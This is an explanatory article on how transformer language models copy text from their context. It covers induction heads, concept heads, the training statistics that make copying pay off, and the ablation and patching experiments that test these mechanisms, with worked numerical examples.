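# How language models repeat text from their context, and how setting a style differs from dictating the words

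## What is copying from context, and why do models learn it?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it predicts a likely next piece, adds that piece to the end and repeats the process. Everything the model can read when it makes a prediction, including what it has already written, is its *context*. Much of what models write depends on particular passages in the context, and the dependence takes several forms. Suppose that the context contains this notice:

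> The ferry leaves Oban at nine. Passengers with bicycles board first.

A model might write the same eleven words in the same order, which is verbatim copying. It might write "Cyclists get on ahead of everyone else for the 9 a.m. boat from Oban", which keeps the facts but hardly any of the wording. Or it might write "The library closes at six. Readers with overdue books pay at the desk." This version drops the ferry and keeps only the style, meaning features of wording, tone and structure that many different texts can share. Here, the style is two short, flat statements of the kind people print on signs.

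Only one text is a verbatim copy of the notice, while dozens of sentences would pass as paraphrases and the number of texts in the same style has no obvious limit. A request for the notice itself is therefore much stricter than a request for something like it. Verbatim copying and the copying of meaning also use different mechanisms, which *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) traces to separate components that work in parallel.

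### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called *tokens*. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In an example from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, "potatoes" is two tokens, "pot" and "atoes". GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit*. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, set out the standard arithmetic. The model condenses its reading of the context into one list of numbers, a vector h. Each token v has a learned vector of its own, w_v, and its logit z_v is the dot product of w_v and h. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities:

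p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

An ordinary language model copies text by raising the logits of tokens that appear in its context, not by pasting text. It produces a copy if the right token is chosen at every step. For example, in a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If a component inside the model adds 3 to the last logit because that token followed the current one earlier in the context, the last token's probability rises to 47%, equal to the first's, and the middle token's drops to 6%.

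To train a model, developers run it over a huge body of text and, at each position, compute a *loss* of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss. If copying lowers the loss, the procedure tends to find weights that make the model copy, even though nobody instructs it to.

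### Layers and attention heads

Most current language models are *transformers*, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. A component can read information that another component wrote to the stream many layers earlier.

Each layer has several *attention heads*, which move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) describes the operation as matching, in which the head compares the query at the current position with the keys of the tokens so far and reads the values of the keys that match best. Specifically, the head takes the dot product of the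 query with each key, applies a softmax to turn the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. The total is added to the residual stream at the current position.

An attention head uses keys to determine where it reads and values to determine what information it retrieves. This separation makes copying easy, because a head can find a position by one property, such as the preceding token, and retrieve another, such as the token at that position. An *induction head* works this way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it as a head that finds an earlier instance of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely.

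Looking back at earlier occurrences of a token is a small part of what attention does. Oskin measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a freely downloadable model with about seven billion weights, while it processed passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sinks", tokens such as the start-of-text marker that absorb a head's attention when no other token is useful. Of the rest, about half went to the nearest 64 tokens, and only about 6% went to an earlier occurrence of the current token or to a token beside one.

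The small share is a little misleading, though. Oskin also picked out sixteen heads that read further back and used them to build a rule that copies whatever followed the current token at the place these heads attend to. The rule applied at between a tenth and a fifth of positions. Adding it to a simple word predictor brought the predictor closer to the model's predictions than adding any rule built without attention did.

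### Copying and memorisation

A model can also reproduce text that is nowhere in its context, because its weights retain traces of some training documents. Researchers call this *memorisation*, and the right opening words are enough to trigger it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. It did so for many documents, especially the licences attached to software and other works. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls this kind of exact continuation "discoverable memorization".

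Random text gives the clearest example of copying, because a model is very unlikely to have seen the same sequence in training. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) gave models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and scored the models' prediction of the 25th. A model that reliably gets it right must be using the context.

With ordinary text, copying from context is harder to distinguish from recall. If someone pastes a famous licence into a prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the model can draw on both its weights and its context, so a perfect copy does not show which it relied on. A match with training text also does not prove that the model stored that text. *Train Once, Answer All* describes an experiment designed to replicate an earlier finding that models sometimes exactly complete a passage that was not in their training data verbatim.

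*FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models also very often learn facts and styles from training documents without memorising any of those documents verbatim. Developers have suppressed memorisation and copying from context with different changes to training. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, describes leaving selected tokens out of the loss. The models showed no verbatim memorisation, even of book passages that the developers had inserted into the training data up to 128 times. Şahin and colleagues instead left out tokens that complete a pair already present in the context, and the resulting model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below that of an ordinary model.

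### Why training rewards copying

Text repeats itself far more than it would by chance. In *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, Church (2000) showed this with the name Noriega. If a document mentions the name with probability p, and mentions are independent, the probability of two mentions is p². Church found that it was closer to p/2, which means that a document that has used the name once has about a one in two chance of using it again. For a name that appears in one document in a thousand, two mentions would occur in about one document in two thousand, rather than one in a million.

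Developers of speech recognisers used this long before transformers existed. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (1994) describes a "cache" model that combined fixed word statistics with a distribution over the most recent words. This improved the language model's performance by 8% to 23%. The cache helped least at the start of a document, when it was still empty.

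A standard transformer has no built-in cache of this sort, but it can get the same gain by learning to use the repetition in its training text. Godey and Artzi, who added an explicit copying component to a transformer, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, already appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context. For an experiment in training a model without copying, Şahin and colleagues counted the tokens that completed a *pair* of tokens already seen in the context. They found 12.7 billion (31.7%) among 40 billion tokens from the Pile, another large corpus. Their examples of recurring sequences are "the Dursleys" in Harry Potter and "public static void" in Java code.

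The 60% figure counts single tokens, including every comma and every "the" after the first. The 31.7% figure requires the preceding token to match as well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a ten-token sequence that makes the difference easy to see:

A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens have all occurred before, so by the single-token count 40% of the sequence is repetition. Only the second B, which follows A again, and the second F, which follows E again, complete a repeated pair, so the pair count gives 20%. Aoyama and colleagues call the rate at which tokens recur *frequency*, which is 0.4 here. *Reliability* is the share of those recurrences that are followed by the same token as before, which is 0.5. Copying the token that came next last time helps only to the extent that reliability is high.

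The figures 31.7 and 60 come from different corpora and different context lengths, so dividing the first by the second would not give the reliability of natural text. Şahin and colleagues used the training set-up of the Pythia models, whose context is 2,048 tokens, and a longer context contains more repeats.

The 31.7% figure is also a rough guide to how much copying can help prediction. It counts "of the" whenever that pair has occurred before, even if several other words have followed "of" since, and even though a model would often guess "the" after "of" without the context. It also misses near-repeats, since "National" with a leading space and "National" without one are different tokens. When Şahin and colleagues counted similar tokens as matches, using a deliberately loose threshold, the share rose to 52.5%.

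The presence of repetition in text does not show that it causes models to copy, so Aoyama and colleagues tested this directly. They trained 60 small models on artificial text, which they generated from real word-pair statistics while setting frequency and reliability to chosen values. At a reliability of 0.1, induction heads never formed, however often single tokens recurred. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed once reliability rose above 0.2. An equation fitted to the results was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. We would expect this if models learn to copy because copying lowers the loss, since a word that recurs with different neighbours each time gives a model nothing to copy.

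Natural text easily has enough repetition for models to learn copying. Aoyama and colleagues report that stretches of 1,024 tokens with no repeated pair of tokens are very rare, if they exist at all. The models in the artificial-text experiment had only 50 million weights and read 64 tokens at a time, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large models, though I expect the direction of the effect to hold.

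Şahin and colleagues also found it hard to stop models from copying without changing the training text. In one trial, they reset any head that began to behave like an induction head to random values, and the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as an untouched model. In another, they penalised the attention pattern, and the model learned to copy by reading from a position one step along.

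Models tend to learn to copy abruptly. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) found that training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy at copying from context jumped only at about 15 billion. Aoyama and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first billion tokens. When they formed depended on how much text the model processed per update, not on model size. The two works measured different things under different training set-ups, so their results do not conflict, but neither gives a general rule for the timing.

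### Three places to control an output

After training fixes a model's weights, people can still influence its output by changing the prompt, the internal activations, or the rule that picks each token.

The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies, and it works by changing the context. For the ferry notice, the prompt might be "Repeat the notice word for word" or "Write a notice for a library in the same style".

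Activations are the vectors that the model computes as it reads. Researchers intervene on them partly to find out what a component does. *Ablation* means switching a component off, or replacing its output with an average, to see what the model loses. Şahin and colleagues replaced a head's output at the last position with its mean over 10,000 samples of training text, then measured the change in the probability of the correct copied token. A fall in that probability means that the head had been contributing to the copying. A *steering vector* is a vector that researchers add to the activations to change what the model writes. One common way to make one is to subtract the average activations on, for example, casual texts from the average on formal texts. Adding the result while the model writes makes formal wording more likely.

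The picking rule chooses a token after the model has produced its probabilities. A greedy rule takes the most probable token, and a sampling rule draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers can modify either rule, such as by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared or by forbidding every token but one. A rule that permits only "The", then only "ferry", then only "leaves" will produce the notice whatever the model predicts. Prompts and steering vectors don't guarantee the wording, because they change the probabilities and the rule still chooses the token.

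## How does an induction head copy a token?

Suppose the ferry notice from Oban starts over, so the context reads "The ferry leaves Oban at nine. Passengers with bicycles board first. The ferry". A model that copies should continue with "leaves". To do that, an attention head at the second "ferry" has to read from the position of "leaves", which is relevant only because the token before it was also "ferry". A head that compares the current token with the token at each earlier position would read from the first "ferry" instead, one position too early.

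Transformers get round this with two heads in different layers. A *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream as a label. An induction head in a later layer then compares the current token with these labels and reads from the position whose label matches. The table shows some of the labels, counting each word and full stop as one token.

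| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none |
| 2 | ferry | The |
| 3 | leaves | ferry |
| 4 | Oban | leaves |
| 8 | Passengers | full stop |
| 14 | The | full stop |
| 15 | ferry | The |

At position 15 the current token is "ferry". The matching label is at position 3, so the head raises the logit of the token there, "leaves". If the picking rule selects "leaves", it becomes the current token, the label at position 4 matches, and the head raises the logit of "Oban". The same two steps can repeat until the end of the notice.

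Neither head needs any information about ferries. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* stresses that the rule works for any two tokens, whereas a stored table of common word pairs would work only for the pairs it contains. This generality also causes mistakes. At the full stop in position 13, the induction head promotes "Passengers" because that word followed the previous full stop, but the text continues with "The". The paper gives a real example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Around the time induction heads formed, the model got worse at predicting the first "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. It got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which the paragraph repeats.

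### Matching and copying

Write x_j for the vector in the residual stream at position j, and i for the current position. The head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i and, for every position so far, a key k_j = W_K x_j. Each W is a matrix, a grid of numbers that training has fixed. Leaving out a scaling constant, the rest of the head's work is:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j

a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))

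output(i) = Σ_j a(i, j) W_O W_V x_j

Here a(i, j) is the share of attention that position j receives. W_Q and W_K form the *query-key circuit*, which determines where the head reads. W_V and W_O form the *output-value circuit*, which determines what it writes.

In an induction head, W_Q extracts the identity of the current token and W_K extracts the label, and the score is high when the two match. The token at position j, "leaves" in the example, has almost no influence on whether the head attends there. The output-value circuit turns the identity of "leaves" into a vector that raises the logit of "leaves". Many attention heads have an output-value circuit that copies this way, but induction heads differ from the others in using a key that describes the token before the one they copy.

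Suppose, for illustration, that an induction head can attend to 100 positions, of which one matches with a score of 6 and the other 99 score 0. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the matching position gets 403 / (403 + 99), or about 0.80 of the attention. If full attention would add 8 to the logit of the copied token, this head adds 0.80 × 8 = 6.4. That multiplies the token's odds by exp(6.4), or roughly 600, which raises a probability of 1% to about 86%.

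If two positions each match with a score of 6 but hold different tokens, each position gets about 0.45 of the attention, and each token gains about 3.6. If both tokens started at 1%, both end at about 21%. With ten such matches, all holding different tokens, each token reaches only about 2%. If the two matching positions hold the same token, their contributions add up, so the token gains about 7.1 and reaches 93%, more than it would from a single match.

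An induction head needs a much higher matching score to copy reliably from a long context than from a paragraph. With 10,000 positions instead of 100, a matching score of 6 would draw only 4% of the attention, and the copied token's probability would rise from 1% to about 1.4%. The score would have to be about 10.6 to draw 80% of the attention again.

### Why one layer is not enough

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* explains that induction needs two heads in sequence because a head computes its score from only the two tokens it is comparing. The score cannot depend on a third token unless an earlier head has moved information about that token to one of the two positions. A one-layer model has no earlier head, so the key at position 3 can reflect the token "leaves" and its position, but not the "ferry" before it.

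One-layer models also copy, but more crudely. A head can learn from training text that "leaves" is a plausible word after "ferry", attend to any earlier "leaves" when the current token is "ferry", and make "leaves" more likely to come next. This works for pairs that were common in training but fails for a pair of unrelated tokens that has appeared only once, a few lines above. This method also creates false combinations. If a head makes both "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after an earlier "keep", it must do the same for "in bay" and "at mind", because its rule for where to read and its rule for what to write each depend on only two of the three words.

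An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation better than the bare failure of one-layer models, which could differ from deeper ones in any number of ways. The experimenters built "smeared key" models, in which each head replaces its key with a mixture of the key at that position and the key one position back:

k_j′ = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

Training sets the mixing share s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The change makes a key depend on the preceding token, which is the only thing a single layer lacked. One-layer models with smeared keys then abruptly improved in their use of context, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Two-layer models with smeared keys showed the same improvement earlier than usual.

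Models can get the same result in other ways. Aoyama and colleagues cite theoretical work in which one layer suffices if the model's vectors become exponentially longer, which is impractical. GPT-2 seems to have a second method that uses positions instead of labels. At the second "ferry", an earlier head attends to the first "ferry" and copies its position number, 2, to the second one. The induction head adds one to that number and attends to position 3. This method requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Many later models use *rotary* encoding, which applies position only inside the attention heads.

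### The test with random tokens

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers show it a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Random tokens rule out both recall of memorised text and the cruder copying of one-layer models, which depends on word pairs that were common in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by two properties on such a sequence. *Prefix matching* means that the head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one. *Copying* means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. The prefix-matching score is the average attention on the correct position. For a sequence of n random tokens shown twice, it is:

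PS = (1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

Aoyama and colleagues use n = 50, so position 70 holds the same token as position 20. A perfect induction head at position 70 would put all its attention on position 21. The head in the worked example, with 0.80 of its attention on the match every time, would score 0.80.

To measure copying, Aoyama and colleagues pass the head's output straight through the model's final step, which converts vectors into logits. They discard the negative contributions and calculate how much of the rest goes to the correct token, compared with the other tokens in the sequence. This measures only the head's direct effect on the logits, not any effect it has through later layers.

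A head can score well on prefix matching and poorly on copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes two heads in a model with 13 billion weights. One repeats text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89. The other helps to translate between English, French and German, and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, because it reads from the right word but helps predict a different one. Other models have separate concept induction heads, which copy a word's meaning. Some of the larger models also contain heads that match prefixes but lower the logit of the token they find. The scores vary continuously, so any count of induction heads depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

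A third measure uses the model's output instead of its heads, and counts how often the top prediction is the right token. In Aoyama and colleagues' training runs, this accuracy rose slightly later than the head scores. The delay is partly an artefact of counting only top predictions, since accuracy stays at zero even if the right token climbs from 50,257th place to second.

### How well the two-step account fits real models

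The worked example describes an ideal head, which real heads only approximate. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a measurement of the difference in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. His group took two-layer models and replaced each head's attention pattern with the one the textbook account predicts. They then checked how much of the head's contribution to prediction remained, compared with removing the head.

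Attending only to the preceding token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution, so that head does almost exactly what its name suggests. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, or to the first token of the text when there was no match, preserved about 65%. Also accounting for places where two tokens in a row matched recovered another 10%, so the induction head uses more than a comparison of single tokens.

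A stricter test on a two-layer model restricted the inputs to the induction heads instead of restricting their attention patterns. The query could depend only on the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value only on the token being copied. Every other path carried activations from unrelated text. With all these restrictions, the heads kept only about 35% of their benefit, and restricting the query caused the largest loss. Part of the missing information came from the two tokens before the current one, and part came from first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token and change the current token's representation in a predictable way. Including both sources raised the share of the benefit recovered to 86%.

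Both checks used very small models and measured loss on natural text, so the percentages may not hold for large models. But the checks do show that an induction head in a trained model is not simply a lookup of one token.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the circuit changes with the tokens it has to copy, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each input had five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, plus a mixed condition. For each condition, they ran a program that removes connections between components one by one, as long as the output hardly changes. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

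The circuits' apparent specialisation came mostly from the search program, which has many nearly equivalent connections to choose from. Circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found for only one band and added them to the connections common to all bands, accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the original band. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits.

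Previous-token heads fed induction heads in every condition, and 85% to 100% of this mechanism was common to all five. It was not sufficient by itself. The connections found in every condition recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the connections found in most conditions raised this to at least 99% in every model except the smallest. These extra connections often involved heads that attend to the start-of-text marker or spread their attention widely. Even on this simple task, the two-step circuit depends on many supporting components, many of them interchangeable. The method makes one decision per connection for all positions, so it could not have detected differences between positions.

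### What the 2022 arguments establish

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* hypothesizes that, besides copying, these heads account for most *in-context learning*, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The paper compared 34 transformers and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Its six arguments also make up much of the evidence that induction heads matter in real models, whether or not the hypothesis holds for in-context learning in general.

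Some of the models in the comparison had only attention layers. Others also had *MLPs*, standard components that process each position separately and make a model much harder to analyze. The largest model had 13 billion weights.

| Argument | Models it rests on | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Small and large | Correlational |
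| Smeared keys shift both together | One and two layers | Interventional; weak for large models |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Small only | Causal; strongest without MLPs |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Large, a few examples | Shows that a wider role is plausible |
| The weights of small models reveal how the heads work | Small, without MLPs | Mechanistic |
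| Small and large models give similar measurements | Small to large | Analogy |

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that remove heads. In small attention-only models, these showed that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, because the damaged model was worse at guessing words without help from earlier text and so had more to gain from it. The experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can also disrupt an MLP that depends on its output.

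Nobody ran these removals on the large models in the set, which have more heads to remove and need more compute for each trial. For those models, the evidence is mainly timing. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

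The coincidence across so many models is striking, but a common cause could explain it. Models may learn at that moment to combine heads from different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that nobody has identified. The 2022 paper raises this objection and adds that the large models had only about 15 saved checkpoints each, which makes it easier for two changes to appear simultaneous. I find the evidence convincing that induction heads do a lot of the copying in small models. For large models, the paper shows that the heads exist and that they copy, but not how much of the copying they do.

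### When induction heads form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant of nature. Other work has found induction heads after as few as 64 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different *batch sizes*, the number of text segments that a model processes before each update of its weights, and different context sizes. They fitted a formula for the number of updates U after which induction heads begin to form:

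U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, C is the context size in tokens, and T is a constant of about 574,000. For a batch of 16 segments with 1,024 tokens each, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens of training text. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates to about 2,200 but increases the training text to 71 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more text, which helps explain why reports that count updates seem to disagree with reports that count tokens.

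The formula has no term for model size, yet its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the observed timing (r = 0.986) in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. It has not been tested on larger models or very long contexts.

Induction heads did not form within a billion tokens of natural text when the context was only 4, 8 or 16 tokens long. Tom Lieberum, in another comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reports that models easily learned induction with a context of only 4 tokens when the training data was synthetic. The two results are consistent if learning induction depends on how many useful repeats fall inside the context. Four tokens of ordinary English hardly ever contain one, while a designer of synthetic data can put one in every example.

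Aoyama and colleagues tested how repetition in training data affects induction heads. They held batch and context size fixed and varied the share of training segments that contained a repeated pair of tokens. No induction heads formed when the share was only 30%. Above that, a higher share had no significant effect on when the heads began to form, but it made them develop faster from then on and end up stronger.

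Their experiments with artificial text, in which they controlled how often tokens recur and how reliably the same token follows, also yielded a boundary. The best head should reach a prefix-matching score of about 0.5 when:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The same token has to follow at least 20% of the time if half of all tokens are recurrences, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

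Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads either. Aoyama and colleagues created another set of artificial languages in which each token was independent of the one before it, then added repeated pairs. No head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures showed partial copying in these models, so the result depends somewhat on how one defines an induction head.

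Forming induction heads earlier does not always lower a model's final loss. With a context of 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss, but the loss rose again with batches larger than 64. The total amount of training text was fixed, so larger batches meant fewer updates, and forming the heads earlier did not make up for having fewer updates.

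### When several earlier passages match

Most words in a long text have already occurred many times, usually with different words after them. In the worked example, two equal matches produced a tie between the words that followed them, so which word a real head copies depends largely on how it divides its attention among the matches.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) examined five induction heads in one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also attended about equally to all the repetitions, but included the tokens around each match. Because a model adds up the outputs of its heads, it can combine several of these attention patterns at once.

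The researchers then scrambled the word order in the third repetition, so the words following each match there no longer indicated what came next. Two heads almost stopped attending to that repetition. In a harder test, Saanum and Schulz made three differently scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each three times in a random order. Every word had several earlier matches, but only those from the same version led to the right continuation. Most heads favoured the right version. One of them at first spread its attention over all versions and concentrated on the correct one only after the third block.

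Saanum and Schulz suggest that the model might be learning from its prediction errors as it reads. A simpler explanation covers most of what they saw. If a head matches two or three tokens instead of one, scrambled text stops matching, and the different versions become easy to tell apart. In the ferry notice, for example, the full stop after "first" matches the earlier full stop, but "first" does not match "nine", so a head that compares both tokens should promote "Passengers" less strongly. Their study looked at attention patterns for variations on a single phrase and did not remove any heads, so it is hard to choose between the explanations.

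In ordinary prose, a position tends to receive more attention when it follows a longer match. Oskin compared the attention that a position in Mistral-7B receives with the average at the same distance. Across all heads, a position that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the average attention, and one that followed a two-token match received 3.8 times. The difference was far larger in some heads. One gave 21 times the average attention after one matching token and 176 times after two, with no further gain after three.

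A preference of that size would break the tie in the worked example. If one of the two matches is a token longer and draws 8.5 times as much attention as the other, it gets about 87% of the head's attention and the shorter match gets 10%. The probability of the token after the longer match rises from 1% to roughly 91%, while that of the token after the shorter match stays well below 1%.

The length of the match only partly explains which occurrence the heads copy from. Oskin compared the sixteen far-reading heads behind the copying rule with a simpler rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The two picked the same occurrence only about half the time. Using the heads' selections improved the word predictor's agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with just under 1 point for the best rule based on the text alone and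 about 0.7 points for always copying from the latest occurrence.

In about a tenth of the cases where the copying rule applied, the heads led to the token the model predicted and the longest-match rule did not. In these cases, the earlier occurrence the heads attended to usually shared no preceding token with the current text, and it was the most recent occurrence less than half the time. It typically came from the same scene or concerned the same person. For example, after "to pay the", the heads attended to "to tell the coach" in a scene just before, and after "said the", they attended to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

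Most of these heads sit in the middle of the model, where fifteen or more layers have already updated each position's vector. A key there can reflect the scene or the speaker as well as the previous token, and the same query-key comparison can use that information. Oskin's cases overstate the contrast a little, because selecting disagreements with the longest-match rule favours places where few tokens match. Oskin also did not remove any heads, so the measurements show only where the heads attend, and the model might make some of the same predictions without them.

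## How does a model copy meaning without copying the words?

Copying one token at a time is little help with translation. In an example from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, the French for "potatoes" takes four tokens and the English word takes two, so no French token lines up with the English token the model needs next. The paper, by Sheridan Feucht and three colleagues, attributes models' ability to translate such words to *concept induction heads*, attention heads that copy the meaning of a whole word or name. It argues that these work in parallel with *token induction heads*, which copy single tokens.

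Similarly, people copying text by hand have to copy a string like "oane dnn t" letter by letter, but they can copy "the false azure in the windowpane" word by word if they know English.

Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". Suppose the phrase has appeared once and a second copy has reached "in the". Token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the next word. The model processes text from left to right, so the residual stream can't hold information about the whole word until the last token, "ane".

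The term "dual-route" comes from the psychology of reading. On one account, readers can either turn letters into sounds or go straight from a familiar word to its meaning. Some people lose the letter-by-letter route after a brain injury, and one patient with this damage read CANARY aloud as "parrot".

### Finding the heads

To measure what each head contributes, the researchers used *activation patching*, which takes a component's output from one run of the model, inserts it into another run and measures how the prediction changes. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, illustrates this with the prompt "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", in which "cardinals" is two tokens, "card" and "inals". A second prompt also ends in "I hear the" but never mentions cardinals. The test goes through the heads one at a time:

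1. Run the model on the cardinals prompt and save the head's output at the last "the".
2. Run the model on the other prompt, but replace the same head's output at the last "the" with the saved one.
3. Check whether "card" becomes more likely as the next token. If it does, the head has copied at least that token.
4. Add "card" to the end of the other prompt and check whether the patch also makes "inals" more likely.

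Step 4 identifies the concept heads. The prompt now contains "card" in both the patched and unpatched runs, so patching a head that carried only that token should make little difference. If patching a head makes "inals" more likely, the head's output at "the" probably included information about the whole word, which later layers passed on to the next position.

The actual experiment used random tokens in place of "I hear the". Write c_1, c_2 and so on for the tokens of a word or name, and r_1, r_2 and so on for a run of random tokens. The two scores for a head h are:

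concept score(h) = average over c of [P(c_2 | h patched) − P(c_2 | h not patched)]

token score(h) = average over r of [P(r_1 | h patched) − P(r_1 | h not patched)]

The concept score is the average gain in probability for the second token of an upcoming word, and the token score is the average gain for the next random token. The concepts were 1,024 subjects from a dataset of facts, such as the bass player Paul Chambers.

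A head that carried any list of upcoming tokens would also get a high concept score, even with no information about words. To check for this, the researchers measured the gain for r_2, the second token of a random run. In all four models tested (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b), the largest gains for r_2 were at most a third of the largest gains for names.

Few heads scored high on both measures. The concept heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The scores agreed loosely with attention patterns. In Llama-2-7b, the token score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept score had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token of the next word. Some heads serve both functions, including one that has the third-highest token score in the model but also attends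 to "ane", the last token of "windowpane".

The top concept head in Llama-2-7b scores only 0.0011, about ten times as high as the runner-up. Patching this head raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. Scores this small are enough to rank the heads, but not to show that the model depends on them.

Some of OLMo-2-7b's best concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop out of token heads. But Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that concept heads still form when training leaves repeated sequences out of the loss, so they don't seem to depend on training that rewards copying.

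### Removing one route at a time

To test whether the heads matter, the researchers ablated more and more of them, starting with the highest-scoring, and gave the models word lists. Each prompt had a numbered list of ten words, then a second list that stopped at the number 10, so the model had to supply the last word. In one translation prompt, the tenth French word is "saumons", so the right answer is "salmon". Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms, capital letters or a plain copy, and one used items made of random tokens. The table shows the pattern in Llama-2-7b.

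| Task | Example | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | any insp → any insp | Fails | Survives |
| Copying English words | coin → coin | Survives | Survives |
| Capital letters | coin → COIN | Survives | Survives |
| Translation | chiens → dogs | Survives | Drops sharply |
| Synonyms and antonyms | messy → neat | Survives | Drops sharply |

English words survive both ablations because either route can copy them. Nonsense copying and translation fail under different ablations, which is much better evidence for separate routes than either failure alone. If nonsense copying had failed only because the task is fragile, removing the concept heads should have damaged it too.

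The two kinds of head are less clearly separated in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, although the model still copied and capitalised English words fairly well. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that Pythia's two routes may not have fully separated because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. In all four models, including Pythia, removing concept heads hurt the meaning-based tasks far more than the surface tasks.

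The separation was also weaker for single-token words. We would expect this, since the next token is then also the end of the next word.

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) supports the distinction with a different intervention that cuts connections but leaves the heads in place. The intervention stops the tokens around a name from attending to the name, but the position where the model writes its answer can still attend to every part of the name. The model then has trouble copying the name's exact tokens but can still recover the concept. This fits the token induction circuit, because the cut probably removes some of the previous-token labels.

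### Paraphrases from a damaged model

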